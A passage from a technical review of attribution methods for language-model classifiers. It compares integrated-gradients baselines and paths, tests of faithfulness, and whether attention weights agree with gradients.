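The argument from symmetry is even weaker. Lerma and Lucas showed that symmetry constrains the path only for pairs of inputs that start at the same value and end at the same value. For other pairs, the path may curve. They constructed a curved path that meets the definition, though they call it artificial and see no reason to prefer it. In a text, the inputs are the individual numbers in the embeddings, and two of these almost never have exactly the same value, so symmetry barely constrains the path.

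Other sets of axioms do single out integrated gradients. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove that among paths that never double back, only the straight line both preserves symmetry and gives the same scores when an input's units change, say from metres to centimetres. Apollo Research proposes a different requirement for attributing one hidden layer to the layer before it. If the coordinates are rotated so that the whole input vector lies along one axis, that axis should get all the credit. A path that bends away from the straight line would give some credit to other axes. Apollo Research's proof sketch also relies on the cost-sharing theorem, so it needs the same repair. The requirement is attractive for hidden layers, which have no natural axes. It is less compelling at the input, where people want scores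 for tokens and a rotation could mix the embeddings of different tokens.

All of these theorems take the baseline as given. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They ask researchers to report the baseline and path with their results. This seems the right lesson. Integrated gradients gives a user scores that satisfy the axioms, but the axioms can't establish that those scores are correct for a particular model and text.

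### What the baseline stands for

Completeness means that the scores explain the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so changing the baseline changes what they explain. This is true even for a model too simple to need an integral, such as one that adds the one-number embeddings of two tokens. If the embeddings are 2 and 1, a baseline of 0 for each token gives scores of 2 and 1. A baseline of 1.5, the average of the two embeddings, gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so the second token's score changes from positive to negative. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first is relative to a zero embedding and the second to an average one. The middling score that integrated gradients gave "eastwood" therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

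Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists the zero vector, padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text as possible baselines for language models. It warns that the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends the zero vector as the baseline for text. It acknowledges that this vector is not a valid input, but argues that training leaves unimportant words with short embeddings, so a vector of length zero represents complete unimportance. This argument is weaker for transformers because LayerNorm rescales short vectors.

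Padding is the filler that software adds to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Models normally ignore it, so it could represent "no information", but Enguehard objects that because training never adjusts the padding embedding, it could lie close to some words and far from others. He prefers the mask token, which encoders such as BERT learn to treat as a hidden word. Using it measures how the output depends on knowing the words rather than having to guess them. But BERT's training hides only about 15% of the tokens in a text, so a text made entirely of mask tokens is still *out of distribution*, which means unlike anything in the model's training data.

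Using an average embedding as the baseline compares the words with typical ones, although the average of thousands of word vectors is not itself a word. Using another real text gives a more specific comparison. If "the film was bad" is the baseline for "the film was good", integrated gradients attributes the whole difference in the model's output to "good". The other three words score exactly zero because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$ and their embeddings are the same in both texts.

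Integrated gradients also gives a score of zero to any token that equals its baseline, however much the model relies on it, just as gradient × input always gives black pixels a score of zero. In text, this mostly affects special tokens. Potts replaces the words with padding but keeps the markers at the start and end of the text, so both markers score zero. This is reasonable for studying the words, but the scores can't show whether the model reacts to a marker.

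*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends choosing a baseline on which the model's output is near zero, so that the attribution scores account for the whole output. If a classifier gives a blank text an 80% probability of being positive and a review 99%, the scores add up to only the 19-point difference. A near-zero output is not enough, though. A tiny adversarial change to a photograph can reduce the output for a class to zero while leaving the picture full of detail, and using that picture as the baseline would introduce artifacts into the attribution scores.

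Averaging the scores over several baselines reduces the dependence on any single one. Completeness then holds with respect to the average output over those baselines, as Lundstrom and colleagues show. But the user has to choose a collection of baselines instead of one, and the computation grows with the size of the collection. Apollo Research considered both zero and the dataset average as baselines for hidden layers, but found no principled way to choose.

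### Between two words

In text, the path has the same problem as SmoothGrad's noise, because a point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding token usually isn't the embedding of any word. Integrated gradients averages gradients at such points, although the model was never trained on them.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path close to real words. Their method starts at the input word and picks an anchor word from its nearest neighbours. If any number in the anchor's embedding lies outside the range between the input word and the baseline, the method replaces it with a value inside that range, so the path never doubles back. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor.

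They tested the method on three encoders and three sets of film reviews. Two of their measures were *comprehensiveness*, how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the top-scored fifth of the words is removed, and *sufficiency*, how far it falls when only those words are kept. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. The new method beat the comparison methods in eight of the nine combinations of encoder and dataset. For DistilBERT on one of the datasets, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310.

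It is less clear that staying near real words caused the improvement. The average distance from the path to the nearest word fell by only a third in that case, from 0.344 to 0.229. When Sanyal and Ren chose the anchor at random from the whole vocabulary, they got about 90% of their best version's improvement on a third measure for the longest reviews. People who ranked the explanations preferred the new method's, but that is evidence only that the explanations are plausible.

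Enguehard then repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline instead of padding. These are his comprehensiveness figures for DistilBERT on the Stanford film-review sentences:

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.466 | 0.473 |

The discretized path beat the straight line on comprehensiveness in all nine combinations of model and dataset when the baseline was padding, but the straight line won all nine when the baseline was the mask token. Gradient × input, which uses neither token, scored 0.112 for this model in both rounds, so the test had not become easier. Much of the discretized path's apparent advantage therefore came from compensating for a poor baseline.

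The last row of the table is Enguehard's own method, sequential integrated gradients. He objects to moving all the words at once because the intermediate sentences may mean something quite different from the original. For each word in turn, his method moves only that word from the mask token to its actual embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence unchanged. With the mask baseline, it had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations.

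Completeness now holds for each word separately. Before the final rescaling, a word's score equals the output on the full text minus the output with that word masked. Masking the word and running the model again gives the same number without gradients. For a whole word, sequential integrated gradients is therefore a slow way to compute an ablation score, which helps explain why it does well on tests that remove words. It also has the same weakness as removing words one at a time. In the product example, it gives 6 and 6, just as gradient × input does.

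The method requires considerable computation because each word needs its own path. Enguehard's run on 2,000 long reviews took about five days for BERT on a single graphics processor. Reducing the steps to 10 per word shortens the computation. On short sentences of about 25 words, this required as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients with 250 steps and still gave higher comprehensiveness (0.373 against 0.352).

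Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, propose another curved path that stays close to real words, and report improvements on nearly all of the same kinds of measures for sentiment and question answering. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a geodesic, the shortest path on a curved surface, and argues that this path can also preserve symmetry for the particular network being studied. Given Enguehard's results, it would be sensible to test any new path with more than one baseline.

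### A model that learns what absence means

Another approach is to train the model so that a good baseline exists. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model from Guide Labs. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with mask tokens, and the model learns to restore the originals. The share ranges from none to all and is drawn separately for each block of text, so the model regularly trains on both lightly masked and almost fully masked passages. BERT, by contrast, is trained with a small, fixed share of mask tokens.

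Madsen and colleagues argue that the mask token becomes a learned representation of "no information at this position", and they use it as the baseline for integrated gradients. In their view, ordinary decoders have no equivalent because they learn only to predict the next token and are never taught to read a zero vector or a padding token as the absence of a word. They argue more broadly that an attribution is valid only if the model has trained on the altered inputs that the attribution relies on. Most of the large text generators in use are ordinary decoders, so this problem affects most current applications of integrated gradients.

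Madsen and colleagues' argument is convincing about the mask-token baseline but not about the path from it to the actual word. They describe the points along that path as states the model trained on, but in training the model receives either a mask token or a word, never a vector 40% of the way from one to the other. Sanyal and Ren set out to solve this problem.

Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as the change in the output's logit when a mask token replaces the input token, so integrating along a path may not be necessary. Their formula moves one token's embedding at a time. If the other tokens stay fixed, the integral equals that change exactly, as in Enguehard's method, and a single extra forward pass would give the same number without evaluating the model at unfamiliar points. If all the tokens move together, the scores sum to the total change in the logit but no longer match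 the definition.

A learned mask token also means "some word is hidden here" rather than "there is no word here". If a mask token replaces "hated" in "I hated this dreadful film", the model can probably still predict that the missing word is negative. The score for "hated" then reflects only what the word adds to that prediction, and a user might wrongly conclude that the model made little use of the word.

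Madsen and colleagues' four measures of interpretability all concern the model's internal concepts, so none of them tests whether the token scores are more faithful than those for an ordinary decoder. Their model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Even so, training a new model is a lot of work to get a better baseline. Madsen and colleagues note that earlier work introduced masking during fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a task. They expect this to give weaker guarantees, but it is more practical for someone who already has a model to explain.

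## How can anyone tell whether an attribution is correct?

Nobody knows the true attribution scores for a trained language model, so researchers test attribution methods against a substitute. Bastings and colleagues list several that others have used, including people's views of which words matter, the scores from another attribution method, and the change in the model's output when words are removed. These substitutes have led to conflicting recommendations. Comparing scores with people's views tests only whether the scores seem plausible, and agreement with another method means little unless someone has already shown that method to be correct. Most tests therefore change the input words and measure the effect on the output.

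### Measuring the effect of removing words

The two most common measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that an attribution ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

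where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those tokens and $f(r)$ is the probability when only those tokens remain. An attribution may do well on only one of these. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for the classifier, an attribution that finds only "superb" will do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their measures were the best ones, and called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

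Both measures also depend on how many tokens count as top-ranked. The *area over the perturbation curve* avoids choosing a single number. It removes the tokens one after another, from the highest score down, and averages the falls in probability:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big( f(x) - f(x_{1..k}) \big)$$

Here $x_{1..k}$ is the text without its top $k$ tokens, and $L$ is the largest number removed. The result is then averaged over many texts.

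In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) applied a sentiment classifier to an excerpt from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". They ranked the words with integrated gradients and replaced them in that order with a token that stands for an unknown word.

| Word replaced | Probability of "positive" | Fall from the start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1% | 0 |
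| "beautiful" | 97.6% | 1.5 |
| "images" | 96.4% | 2.7 |
| "solemn" | 71.7% | 27.4 |
| "The" | 86.0% | 13.1 |
| "and" | 94.8% | 4.3 |

The falls add up to 49.0 percentage points, and dividing by 6 gives an area of about 8.2. The same attribution has a comprehensiveness of 27.4 points if one replaces the top three words but only 4.3 if one replaces the top five, because the classifier becomes confident again when "words" is the only word left. If one deletes the top three words instead of replacing them, the probability falls to 88.0%, so comprehensiveness is 11.1 points.

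### Early evidence for gradients

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova et al. (2020) used a measure of this kind to compare gradients with other methods. They trained BERT and two older kinds of network on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and judging the sentiment of tweets. They masked the 10% of tokens that each method ranked highest, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and computed the area under the curve of the model's performance. A lower area is better, because performance drops early when the tokens the model relies on most are masked first.

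On the sentence pairs, BERT's area was 56.1 for a random ranking, 48.1 for LIME, 38.0 for the gradient norm and 37.1 for gradient × input with the L2 norm of the products. An ablation method that zeroes one token at a time scored 55.2, little better than random, which is surprising because the test also removes tokens. Part of the reason may be that the method replaced tokens with zeros, while the test replaced them with mask tokens. Results on the tweets were similar. Atanasova and colleagues also measured other properties, such as whether similar models get similar explanations, and concluded that gradient-based methods were the best overall.

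That conclusion leaves out two failures. Gradient × input scored 57.0 on the sentence pairs, slightly worse than random, when the researchers averaged the products instead of taking their norm. On the film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, the gradient norm scored 49.1, no better than the random ranking's 49.3.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, also tested short texts but got a much less favourable result. They removed tokens from film-review sentences until BERT changed its prediction. They had to remove 65% of the tokens in the order given by gradient × input, 63% in the order given by integrated gradients, and 66% in random order. The two studies used different datasets and measures, so it is hard to say why their results disagree.

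### Text the model has never seen

A more basic problem with all of these numbers is that the test can't separate two possible causes of a fall in probability. The model may have lost the evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to a strange input, and removing the words produces both. A sentiment classifier learns from whole sentences, and "The", three unknown-word tokens and "words" do not make a sentence.

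Crothers and colleagues measured how strange masking makes a text by comparing classifiers' internal vectors for normal and masked texts. The classifiers were built on BERT and on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with longer and better-tuned training. On film-review excerpts that averaged 12 tokens, masking two tokens moved the vectors far from those of normal excerpts. Longer texts changed less with each masked token, but the researchers had to mask many more tokens to change the prediction.

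Fidelity scores based on masking are useless for comparing models. Crothers and colleagues masked tokens in order of their integrated-gradients scores until the predicted class changed, and defined fidelity as one minus the average share of tokens masked. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa detected toxic comments about equally well (90.3 and 90.7 out of 100), but BERT's fidelity was 30.4 and RoBERTa's was 11.8. RoBERTa's prediction never changed for 86% of the comments, however many tokens the researchers masked, compared with 9% for BERT.

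About 91% of the comments in the dataset are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should not make it toxic. A model that correctly keeps classifying the comment as harmless gets a low fidelity score, so RoBERTa's lower score does not show that it is harder to explain. On a dataset of tweets about climate change, RoBERTa had the higher fidelity.

The same objection applies to the main result of *Enjoy the Salience*. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT with an extra loss term that pushes its attention towards informative words. They reported more faithful explanations because fewer tokens had to be removed before the prediction changed. But this compares two different models, and the new model's predictions may be easier to change whichever tokens are removed. Results for a random token ranking on each model would help to settle this, but the paper gives only one random figure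 per dataset.

Crothers and colleagues still accept these scores for comparing attribution methods on a single model. That is more reasonable, since the model's quirks are then the same for every method. Some of the problem remains, because a method that picks out nouns leaves a different kind of broken sentence from one that picks out "the" and "of", and the model may handle one kind better.

### Retraining on the damaged inputs

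If the model has never seen damaged inputs, one can train it on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach for images and called it remove and retrain, or ROAR. The researchers rank the pixels of every image by attribution, replace the top-ranked ones with an uninformative value, and train a new model on the altered images. Because the new model was trained on damaged images, if its accuracy is lower than the original's, the missing pixels must have held information that the remaining ones lack.

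The obvious drawback is the amount of training required. The researchers trained five models for every method at every level of removal. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three training runs each, 120 in total, and used a small image dataset because the standard large one would have taken too long.

It is also unclear what to conclude when accuracy does not fall, because the missing inputs may have been unimportant or others may have held the same information. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), integrated gradients scored badly because accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The researchers suspected that the test favours smooth maps, and when they smoothed their own method's maps, its result improved. *On Pitfalls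 of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported a persistent bias of this kind. A likely explanation is that neighbouring pixels are so similar that a new model can fill in scattered gaps, whereas using a blurry map removes whole patches.

Words have no such neighbours, but several words in a text can carry the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text by working in rounds. They mask a share of the top-ranked tokens, retrain the model, recompute the scores on the masked text, and mask more tokens. If "superb" is masked in the first round and the retrained model relies on "excellent" instead, the second round can mask that word too. They tested four kinds of importance score on eight datasets with LSTMs and RoBERTa, and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, with no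 single method best overall.

Retraining still leaves a problem, because the new model is not the one being explained. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on Spielberg's name and ignores the adjectives. A perfect attribution would highlight the name. A new model trained without the name would learn to use the adjectives and might be just as accurate, so the perfect attribution would fail the test. ROAR shows which inputs hold information about the label, but a model need not use all of that information.

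*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids most of the retraining. The researchers fine-tune the model once on texts with masked tokens, then use that model for both its normal task and the test. At each step they check statistically that the masked text is not out of distribution, and they count an attribution as faithful only if masking its top tokens hurts performance more than masking random ones. This seems to avoid ROAR's worst flaw, because the model being tested is the same one the attribution explains. But the method only works for people who can choose how to fine-tune their model, so it can't be applied to a model already in use.

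### Planting the answer

Bastings and colleagues took a different approach and planted tokens in the data, so they knew in advance which tokens were important. They used three rules to set the labels. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The researchers inserted the tokens into copies of real texts, relabelled the copies by the rule, and added them to the original data, which made each dataset 20% larger.

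Two checks confirm that the models learned the rules. On new texts with planted tokens, every BERT model was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts, which is chance, so the other words did not help predict the label.

The gradient norm succeeded on BERT, but the test exposed weaknesses in other methods. Gradient × input's perfect result on the LSTM fell to 35% on long film reviews when a second token had to be present, so a method that passes an easy version of the test may fail a slightly harder one. On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline matched gradient × input to two decimal places, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. With mask tokens as the baseline and logits as the output, it did as well or better on all nine combinations of dataset and rule, but never beat the gradient norm.

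This is the most convincing of the tests because it needs no damaged text and has a known answer, but that answer is artificially simple. In a real review, a verdict may rest on small contributions from thirty words, and success at finding one decisive token is poor evidence that a method can divide credit among thirty. The test also ignores signs, so the gradient norm's lack of them does not lower its score. Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts with two possible labels.

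### Rewriting instead of erasing

Damaged text is an even greater problem for decoders, since most never see a mask token in training. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* replaces the top-ranked words with other words that fit. It tests attributions for Gemma-2b, a small decoder from Google, which predicts the label of a text as its next token. A second language model, fine-tuned to fill gaps in a text so that the result suits a given label, supplies the replacements.

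The researchers first mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores. The editor fills the gaps with text meant to change Gemma's answer to its second-choice label. If the answer does not change, the researchers mask another 10%, up to 50%. An attribution is better if fewer tokens must be replaced to change the answer.

To check whether the edited texts were normal, the researchers counted a text as out of distribution if an instruction-tuned Gemma model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. Replacing the words that the gradient norm ranked highest with unknown-word tokens put 97.5% of the texts out of distribution. Erasing the words reduced this to 19.9%, and using the three editors reduced it to between 1.4% and 8.3%. Rankings of the attribution methods also largely agreed across the editors, but not across the cruder kinds of removal.

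For a Gemma model fine-tuned on the task, hardly any text counted as out of distribution, however the researchers damaged it. They conclude that fine-tuned models tolerate damage better. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens a model's knowledge of what normal language looks like, so the check may have failed to detect text that was out of distribution.

On film-review sentences, one editor had to change 33.5% of the tokens to flip the fine-tuned Gemma's prediction when the editor followed the gradient norm, and 44.6% when it followed a random ranking. The gap was smaller for the instruction-tuned Gemma (41.4% against 44.8%), and on news articles no method consistently beat random. The 50% limit reduces these differences because a text whose prediction never flips still counts as 50%.

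The gradient norm may also have an unfair advantage here, because it measures how strongly the output responds to changes in a token, and the editor searches for tokens whose change will move the output. A token can be a good place to edit without having contributed much to the original answer. Tests that remove words favour sequential integrated gradients in the same way. Crothers and colleagues also worry that a test that closely resembles an attribution method may only be checking one explanation against another. The editor further limits the test, since it may rewrite some words better than others or find a cue that flips the answer for an unrelated reason.

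### Keeping the same amount of text

Another way to make removal gentler is to use the scores as probabilities, as in two "soft" measures that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024. For soft sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding; otherwise, the embedding is replaced with zeros. The measure is how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the original ones. Soft comprehensiveness reverses the chances, so high-scoring tokens usually have their embeddings replaced.

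Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that soft sufficiency favors methods that give high scores to everything. Such methods keep more of the text, and a model with more text to read will usually stay closer to its original output. On film reviews with Llama, integrated gradients kept 18 tokens on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.089. Random scores kept 80 tokens and got 0.132, which counts as the better result.

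Their correction raises every score to the same power, $s_i^{\alpha}$, and picks $\alpha$ so that the average equals a chosen value $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53. The order stays the same, but the model now receives more of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. At each value of $\pi$, every method keeps the same expected number of tokens.

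They also propose an attribution method of their own, Grad-ELLM. At each chosen layer, it scores token $i$ as

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $v_i$ is the vector that attention collects from the token, $\lambda_i$ is a softened version of its attention weight, and $w_c$ is the gradient of the next-token logit with respect to entry $c$ of the attention block's output. This is close to gradient × input, but applied inside the attention block instead of at the embeddings. The method drops negative scores and adds up the rest over the layers.

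Grad-ELLM has the highest average corrected comprehensiveness on both models in the study, Llama and Mistral, but its lead is fragile. On one model it scores 0.520 and the runner-up scores 0.517. On the other it scores 0.919 against 0.887, but that lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values are several times larger than elsewhere. Without that dataset, three of the comparison methods have a higher average. No method is clearly best on corrected sufficiency.

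More importantly, each method beats random scores only when the model keeps more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs context to do the task at all, or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. Their correction makes the comparison fairer, but the test still replaces words with zero vectors, so the original objection about strange inputs remains.

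### Two ways to remove a word

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, accept that every kind of removal distorts the text, and measure how much the choice of method matters. They keep the top 20% of tokens and either delete the rest or replace them with random tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away a label. In both cases they compare the result with those for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size, and report a "win rate", the share of these sets that the attribution beats.

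They illustrate this with "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", which a model calls positive with a score of 0.78. An empty text scores 0.50. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72, so those two words preserve $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50) = 79\%$ of the signal. The pair beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. With random replacements instead of deletions, the score is 0.61, the pair preserves 39% of the signal, and its win rate is 68%.

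Even 92% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The estimated chance of random tokens doing this well is $(1 + 4)/(50 + 1)$, or about 0.098. That is barely below the researchers' threshold of 0.10, even before they correct for testing many texts.

Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on seven decoders with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. For attention-based scores, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, where the win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement, so neither kind of removal is reliably stricter.

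With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random, and 14 of these used gradients. In one example, the gradient ranked "a" above "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", and did worse than every random set. A raw comprehensiveness score can hide such failures, because removing almost anything from a text lowers the probability. The count of 18 is probably too high, though, because half of the 18 win rates are within five points of 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty report margins of error of about two to six points for other win rates.

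The second kind of removal also produces unnatural text. In the example it produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which is no more like a film review than the two words alone. Agreement between the two kinds of removal is reassuring because they distort the text differently, but the model could still react badly to both.

### What a good score supports

A good score on a removal test is evidence that, for the model and kind of text tested, removing the top-ranked tokens in that particular way affects the output more, on average, than removing the same number of random tokens. The result may not hold for another task, even with the same model and method. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion test, gradients had a win rate of 97.2% for Llama 3.1 on sentence pairs but 46.0% on film-review sentences.

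Applying an average to a single text is also risky. When Basu and Chakraborty tested BERT, gradient scores were significantly better than random for 57% of long film reviews, but for none of 500 short sentences. The test therefore could not confirm the scores for any of the short sentences, but this does not prove them wrong, because short sentences offer few distinct sets of tokens to compare.

A good score does not make an attribution plausible either. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between win rates and overlap with the words people marked as evidence.

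The planted-token test is probably the most useful one for the developer who suspects that "eastwood" affects a sentiment classifier. The developer could add an invented surname to a copy of the training data so that it predicts the label, train a classifier on that copy, and see which attribution methods find the surname. A method that passes is a sensible tool for finding names that the real classifier relies on. To learn whether "eastwood" is one of them, the developer would still have to change the name in real reviews and see whether the predictions change.

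## Do gradients and attention weights agree about which words matter?

When researchers have compared attention weights with gradients, the two have usually agreed only loosely. They measure different things, so a disagreement does not show that either is wrong. Many people who want to know which words a model relied on look at attention weights instead of gradients, as Wang and colleagues did when they searched for cues like "Spielberg". A transformer computes these weights anyway, and they look like importance scores because none of them is negative and they add up to one.

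### What an attention weight leaves out

An attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$ in one head. The head multiplies this weight by $f(x_j)$, the hidden state at position $j$ after the head's matrices have transformed it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that position $j$ therefore contributes $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, so the length of the transformed vector matters as much as the weight. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. Their contributions then have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with the smaller weight contributes over five times as much.

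In BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, these lengths typically range from 0.78 to 1.22 times the head's average. Rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas a word's rarity has almost no relation to its attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore gives common words less influence by making their transformed vectors shorter, and a map of attention weights would not show this.

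An attention weight also leaves out the residual connection, which carries a position's own hidden state past the attention block, and everything that later layers do with the attention output. It doesn't depend on which model output is being explained, either. BERT computes the same weights for the "positive" logit as for the "negative" one, so the weights can't show that "loved" supports "positive" and "thin" supports "negative".

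The gradient of a logit with respect to a token's embedding accounts for all of this, at least for tiny changes. It includes two routes through each head, because changing the embedding changes both the token's value vector and the attention weights on all the tokens.

### Weak correlations

In the best-known comparison, *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained small bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one hidden state per word. A single attention layer averages the hidden states using the weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. Since each word has a single weight, it is easy to see why people displayed the weights as an explanation.

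Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table gives averages over texts, and for datasets with two classes the averages are for the class labelled 0.

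| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and removal, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column is for a simpler network in which each hidden state depends only on its own word. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention agrees less with gradients in the LSTM because its hidden states mix information from all the words, while a heat map assigns each weight to a single word.

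The algebra supports them, but it also shows that the comparison partly builds in the agreement in the last column. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, which cuts off the second of the two routes described above. If $h_s$ is the hidden state at position $s$ and $\theta$ holds the weights of the final layer, the gradient for word $t$ is then proportional to

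$$\sum_s \alpha_s \; \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

In the network without context, only the term with $s = t$ is nonzero, so $\alpha_t$ is a factor of the gradient and the two are bound to correlate. In the LSTM, the sum runs over every position, so the gradient for one word combines the attention weights of all positions.

Gradients and removal scores correlated with each other much more strongly than attention did with either, by about 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Jain and Wallace use this to answer the worry that random ordering among unimportant words had lowered all the correlations. It is weaker evidence against attention, though, because their gradient score is the absolute value of the slope with respect to a word's presence. This is gradient × input without the sign, so it estimates the size of the effect of removing the word. Gradients and removal scores should therefore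 agree, whereas attention weights estimate something else. Jain and Wallace also warn against treating gradients as the ground truth.

### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's second experiment changed the attention weights but kept the hidden states fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". Shuffling the weights randomly among the words changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. An optimiser then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, and found a pattern that emphasised "was". Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was patient records that indicated diabetes, probably because a few telling words decided those cases. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the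 prediction, so a heat map of either pattern is misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, were convinced by the correlations but not by this experiment. A trained network computes its attention weights with a component trained jointly with the rest of the model, whereas the optimiser set each weight freely and separately for every text. The average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, so the optimiser could adjust 179 numbers to match one output, and its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the idea that an explanation must be unique.

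They first checked whether the networks needed attention. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. Little can be learned about attention by shuffling weights the network doesn't need, so they dropped both datasets. On the diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the original network from eight random starting points and found that on some texts the attention weights varied widely between runs, which makes the alternative weights the optimiser found seem less remarkable.

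Next they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. The results partly supported Jain and Wallace. On full film reviews, one of these networks matched the original's F1 score (0.905 against 0.902), though its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. The attention patterns were less extreme than the ones the optimiser had found text by text, but they came from a working network.

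In a last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave several sets of weights to a much simpler network that processes each word without its context, and made it combine the words in those proportions.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
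| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention was the most useful guide on all three datasets, and the adversary's was usually poor. On a fourth dataset, about types of anaemia, the two were equally good. Trained attention weights are therefore not arbitrary, since they pick out words that hold information about the label. But the test does not show that the LSTM relied on those words. Retraining tests such as ROAR have the same limitation.

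The two sides ended with fairly similar positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that adversarial attention weights are a reason for caution when using attention to find the one true explanation of a prediction, but they defend its use for explanations that only need to be plausible.

### Which ranking changes the decision sooner?

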